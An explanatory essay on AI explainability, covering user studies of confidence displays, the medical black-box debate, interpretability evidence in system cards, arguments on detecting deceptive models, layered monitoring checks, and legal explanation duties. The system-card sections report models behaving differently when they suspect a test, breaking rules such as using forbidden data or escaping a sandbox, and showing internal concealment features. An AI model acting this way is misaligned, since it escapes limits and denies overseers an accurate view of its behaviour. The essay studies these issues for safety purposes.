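People seem to use confidence when they see it. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 descriptions of how people had worked with the model, and 90 mentioned its confidence. Some people were likely to distrust an answer if the model's confidence was below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. People mentioned confidence about as often whether or not they saw an explanation.

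The researchers tried to combine the two by explaining only the model's answer when the model was confident, and also explaining the alternative when it was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. People benefit from doubting an answer only if they can find a better one. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy similarly found, in experiments on predicting people's incomes, that showing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust in it but did not by itself improve their decisions.

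Instead of relying on the confidence a model states in words, which is more output from the same network, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. The probe doesn't explain the answer, but it may give the recruiter the number she needs. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that such probes worked better when they used activations from the words that contain the answer, but often failed on kinds of question that were not in their training data. To build a probe for the hiring tool, the engineer would need many past ratings from similar vacancies, and somebody would have to establish which of them were wrong. The engineer would then have to check that the probe's probabilities are calibrated.

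Miller's review found that a cause tends to satisfy people more than a probability alone, so recruiters may still ask for an explanation. The experiments give little reason to think an explanation will improve their decisions unless it helps them check the answer.

### The dispute in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about whether a system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible theories about the body, meanwhile, have often led to harmful treatments. London would require developers to show carefully how accurate a system is for a specific use.

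Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map can show that a model used part of a lung to diagnose pneumonia, but not what the model found there, and the doctor may assume it found what she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, over explanations of individual decisions.

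Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defends the same priority more generally. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with new pacemakers gradually stop checking their pulse. Both groups care about how the device will behave. Shen argues that being able to run a model on any chosen input is necessary and sufficient for judging its behavior, and that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

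The main reply is that accuracy on past patients doesn't tell a doctor enough about an unusual one. A model with high average accuracy can still be usually wrong about a small group, as with the graduates of historically Black colleges, and the doctor's next patient may belong to such a group. Jacovi and colleagues similarly note that models that classify medical samples can do well on samples like those in their training data and poorly on samples with rare features.

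This is a good objection to relying on an overall accuracy figure, but it doesn't show that an explanation would help. The odd apartment was an unusual case too, and people who saw inside the model handled it worse. They needed to notice that the apartment was unusual. Software could warn a doctor that her patient is unusual by comparing the patient with those in the validation data, without explaining the network's reasoning.

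An explanation is more useful when it lets the doctor apply knowledge that the model lacks. Orgad and colleagues say that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that she can't learn this from a list of active pixels. If the model relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, she would be right to ignore its answer, even if the model had been accurate in the past. But the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested did not reliably separate models that relied on such a tag from models that did not. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues therefore applies to the methods available to the radiologist, and Orgad and colleagues describe what a better method would have to provide.

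Even Shen accepts that interpretability has advantages when people can't specify exactly what they want from a model, or have too little data to test it directly. There is often too little data on unusual patients. The two sides could therefore agree that doctors should rely on a model's validated accuracy when there is data on enough similar patients, and disagree mainly about whether current explanations are good enough to make up for missing data.

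### A probability for this case

A probabilistic explanation of a single decision has to give the user a probability that applies to that case. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall. If an explanation shows that the model is much more reliable for some groups of applicants, a loan officer can anticipate when it will be right and use it for those groups, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

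An explanation can help here by identifying which past cases are relevant. Suppose the hiring tool's recommendations matched the later judgement of an expert panel in 95% of 2,000 past applications. The recruiter's applicant trained abroad, and the engineer has found that the tool often misreads foreign qualifications. The tool matched the panel's judgement for only 28 of the 40 past applicants with such qualifications, or 70%. For this applicant, 70% is a better initial estimate of the tool's accuracy than 95%, even though the engineer's explanation covers only a small part of how the tool works.

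The narrower group gives a less precise figure. The 95% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, while the 70% comes from only 40 cases and has a margin of about 14 points. If the recruiter also required the same profession and country, she might have only three past cases left, too few to be useful. She has to choose a group similar enough to be relevant and large enough to give a useful estimate, and the explanation should state both the group and the margin of error.

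Suppose that, compared with ignoring the recommendation and reading the application herself, accepting a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. By the earlier rule, she should accept it only if the probability that it is right exceeds 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. For applicants like this one, that probability is likely between 56% and 84%, with a best estimate of 70%, so she should read the application. If she used the overall figure of 95%, she would accept the recommendation instead.

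## What developers and the law accept as an explanation

The recruiter could look up how the tool had done on 40 similar applicants. A developer about to release a new model has no such record of the failures it worries about most, because the model has not yet been used where it could cause them. The developer has to rely on tests, and some developers now add evidence from inside the model. The law usually becomes relevant later, when someone asks why a company turned her down.

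### Inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish their evidence in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, its risks and the tests behind its release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) is an early example that includes evidence from inside the model. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model reacted openly to being tested about 13% of the time, for instance by refusing to answer.

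Anthropic's researchers used honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, to compare versions of the model from different stages of training. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" became more active on these scenarios as training went on. The researchers then weakened this feature and similar ones, and repeated the automated audits.

In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and could do better by using private data marked "do not use". Normally it refused, but with the feature weakened it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another audit, the model managed a mine whose run-off was poisoning villages. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and stopped, but with the feature weakened it kept maximising production. Any single transcript could be a fluke, so Anthropic bases its claim on totals across many audits.

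Weakening a feature can also push a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. To see whether the features mattered when left unaltered, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 100 honeypots. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned the test too often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, and Anthropic stresses that they do not explain most of the differences between answers.

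Anthropic concludes that recognising tests influences some of the model's behaviour, though the researchers don't yet understand how. This influence might be harmless, since noticing a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

The stronger overall verdict, that Sonnet 4.5 is "very likely" one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, rests on all the tests together. The internal experiments contributed by showing that, even with the features weakened, the model misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Comparison with earlier models is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one, but it doesn't show whether the old one was safe enough.

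### Later system cards

Anthropic used these methods again on Claude Opus 4.5, according to the model's system card. It repeated the experiments on models recognising that they are being tested, and it monitored features while investigating why the model had left out worrying information about Anthropic.

*White-Box Interpretability*, from a third party's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4a* of the same notes, features for concealment were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of concealment. The rule-breaking was already visible in the model's actions, and the features helped researchers judge whether it was an innocent mistake.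 These cases don't show how often the features would reveal a fault that had not yet affected the model's actions.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

The most recent system cards rate risk in a word or two. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased uncertainty. The change was therefore based on how models behaved rather than on a discovery about their internals. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Neither rating is a probability, so a reader can't compare it with a threshold such as 99.9%.

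In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported another "low" rating. Anthropic had tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep it away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test, the real rate could be above 3.1%, so Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and interpretability.

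OpenAI and Google have relied more on other evidence. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results from a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Google's 2025 reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro described tests of whether the model had the skills to act against its developers unnoticed. A model without those skills can't scheme successfully whatever its aims, so developers can make this argument without explaining the network, but only until a model shows those skills in the tests.

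Outsiders can rarely check the internal evidence. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but does not evaluate the models.

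### Amodei's aim for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for much more than this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he describes a future "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He says the company aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable version of the scan within five to ten years.

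Amodei gives no figure for either "most" or "reliably" in this goal. "Most" refers to how many kinds of problem the scan can detect, and "reliably" refers to how often it finds a problem of those kinds. Suppose a scan can detect 80% of the kinds of problem and finds those 95% of the time. If all kinds are equally common, it finds 76% of problems. By the earlier formula, a model with a 20% chance of having a problem before a clean scan would still have a chance of about 6% afterwards. Anthropic could fairly claim to have met its goal with such a scan, but the scan would not justify a decision that requires 99.9% confidence.

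By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% at most. A year and a half later, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the aim of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. Compressing the weights that far keeps the general patterns but loses the unusual cases, where risks often arise. The article cites a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding a group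 of components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

This is the problem of the 99% explanation that fails for one small group, applied to a whole field. It is a strong objection to using a short explanation as proof that a model has no dangerous exceptions, but a weaker one to using it to find a fault, since the engineer can notice that the tool marks down one college without understanding every input. The article also recommends an alternative that its writers have used to change models, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. The evidence against other methods doesn't show that this one would catch the exceptions.

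### Nanda's case for imperfect safeguards

Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, takes a position between these two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He starts from an argument he used to accept, that only interpretability can be trusted to expose a clever deceptive model, because such a model can give testers the answers they want but faking its internal processing would be much harder.

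Nanda accepts that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but he objects that people who point this out don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors and miss things, and a model might learn to arrange its processing so that the tools can't read it. He thinks it is especially hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

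He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current line of research will achieve it for systems far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, for the powerful but less extreme systems he expects first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he says he has come to favour probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective.

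To get around the problem of proving a negative, one reader of the post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for closer to 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Another objection was that a reconstruction can carry over things nobody has understood, because it copies exact activation values whose meaning may differ from their labels. So a reconstruction that performs 99.9% as well as the model doesn't show that people understand 99.9% of the model.

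Another commenter doubted that internal evidence would persuade anyone else that a model was deceptive. That would be a problem for a developer that had to justify withdrawing a profitable product. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments partly avoid this problem, because weakening a feature produced behaviour that anyone can read in a transcript. But someone could still argue that the intervention caused the behaviour.

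### How much a second check adds

Nanda's recommendation depends on the checks making different mistakes. Suppose the company uses two checks, a set of behavioural tests and a probe, and each misses 10% of faults. The share that both miss is

0.10 × (the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses).

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If the second misses 40% of what the first missed, 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both, and the company has paid for a second check that found nothing new. If each check catches everything the other misses, no faults get past both.

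Independence makes adding checks look very powerful, since three independent checks would miss only 0.1% of faults and reach Nanda's 99.9%. But suppose 5% of faults are so well hidden that every check misses them. Each check also misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%:

| Number of checks | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if 5% are hidden from every check |
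|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more checks of this sort would never bring the last column below 5%. Each check's individual miss rate is the same in both columns, so the company can't tell which column applies by testing the checks separately.

To measure how often all its checks miss the same fault, a developer has to plant faults and count the ones that no check catches. By the rule of three, it would need to plant about 3,000 faults, and catch every one with at least one check, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such faults escape all the checks. The result would apply to natural faults only if they resemble the planted ones.

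If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, ten kinds of artificial scenario may all miss the same fault for the same reason. A check on the model's activations can fail for different reasons, which is the best argument for including one. The evidence from Mythos Preview supports this, since the model's internal features indicated concealment where its written reasoning did not.

However, the errors are not fully independent if both checks use the same scenarios. Anthropic ran its internal experiments on Sonnet 4.5 in situations that the model could often recognise as artificial. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in such tests is unlikely to give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world, so it recommends more realistic tests in the card. Its alignment tests also left out images and conversations in other languages, so every check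 would miss a fault that appears only there.

The error rates also depend on how the company combines the checks. The figures above assume that it investigates whenever either check raises an alarm, which catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of sound models, together they flag nearly 10%. Nanda also suggests a way to monitor a model in use with less compute, in which a probe runs on everything and a more compute-intensive check runs only when the probe fires. Both checks then have to catch a fault. If they are independent and each misses 10% of faults, this arrangement misses 19%, more than either check alone. The company can reduce the problem by making the probe very sensitive and using the second check to filter out the false alarms.

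### What companies owe to one person

Amodei thinks it is too early for a law that makes companies scan their models, because it isn't clear what such a law should ask for. He also mentions that the law already keeps opaque models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where decisions have to be explainable. The existing duties are narrower than this may suggest. They mostly concern reasons or measurements, which companies can often supply without looking inside a network:

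| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Is a statistic about a group enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The subject of an automated decision | How the system used her data to reach the result | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |
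| US Regulation B | A person refused credit | The specific main reasons | No, but statistics can help to choose the reasons |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's accuracy and limitations | Largely |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The public | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes |

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about what this meant. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policies in the EU, the US and the UK and found that they often relied on coarse ideas of explanation. The GDPR doesn't specify what type of explanation a person should get or how much is enough, and the paper warned that this could give people only the illusion of a remedy.

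In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

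The court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. For an applicant whom the hiring tool rated 4, it might be "With two years of sales experience, you would have been rated 6." The statement "The tool rates 90% of similar applicants below 6" does not explain how the tool used her own data. The court set no error rate for such explanations, but the words "actually applied" exclude a plausible reason that played no part in her case, even if it often matters in other cases.

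This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when a recruiter makes the final decision but follows nearly every rating the tool gives.

Article 86 of the AI Act explicitly covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including the selection of job applicants, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to her health, safety or rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision", even if it bought the tool from another company and can't see the weights. To explain the system's role, the employer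 could say that it interviews only applicants rated 6 or above and that a recruiter reviewed the rating. The main elements probably include the facts about this applicant that mattered most, though the article doesn't say how precisely the employer must identify them.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force that July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported. For listed uses such as hiring, the new date is December 2, 2027. It is unclear whether the postponement also covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk. Applicants may not be able to rely on the article before the later date.

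### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give her the specific main reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

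So the law requires a faithful explanation but accepts a very partial one. It also lets a lender use statistics about other applicants to help choose the reasons that apply to a particular applicant. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose the averages are 30 points for payment history, 25 for income and 16 for length of employment, and the applicant got 10, 20 and 15. She fell short by 20, 5 and 1, so the lender would give payment history as the first reason and income as the second.

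A scorecard that adds up points shows how much each factor contributed to the result. A neural network assigns no separate points to payment history, so the lender needs another way to divide the result among the factors. An attribution method will always produce a ranking, but the lender still has to show that the ranking reflects what the network did. Changing one factor at a time is a partial test, but it can miss two factors that are each enough for a refusal, because changing one leaves the other in place.

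### Duties that statistics can meet

Other rules concern the system as a whole. Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act require the developer of a high-risk system to tell the organisations that use it about its accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A probabilistic account suits this duty well if the developer states the input distribution. The developer must still supply other information, such as instructions for human oversight.

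New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divide each rate by the highest one. The employer must then publish the results. If the tool selects 51% of men and 48% of women, the ratio for women is 48/51, or 0.94. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require employers to explain a gap, so an employer can comply even if the published ratio is low and nobody knows why.

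Technical standards are meant to cover both kinds of explanation. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI. The first three are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its users should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. The fourth is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output. NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a system can correctly explain a wrong answer. A statistical account fits the fourth principle best, because testing has to determine both the conditions and the confidence. The third requires faithfulness, which a success rate alone doesn't establish.

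ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, starts from the objectives of different groups, such as developers, users and regulators, and describes methods that may meet those objectives at each stage of a system's life. Like NIST's principles, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Neither document specifies how often an explanation may be wrong.
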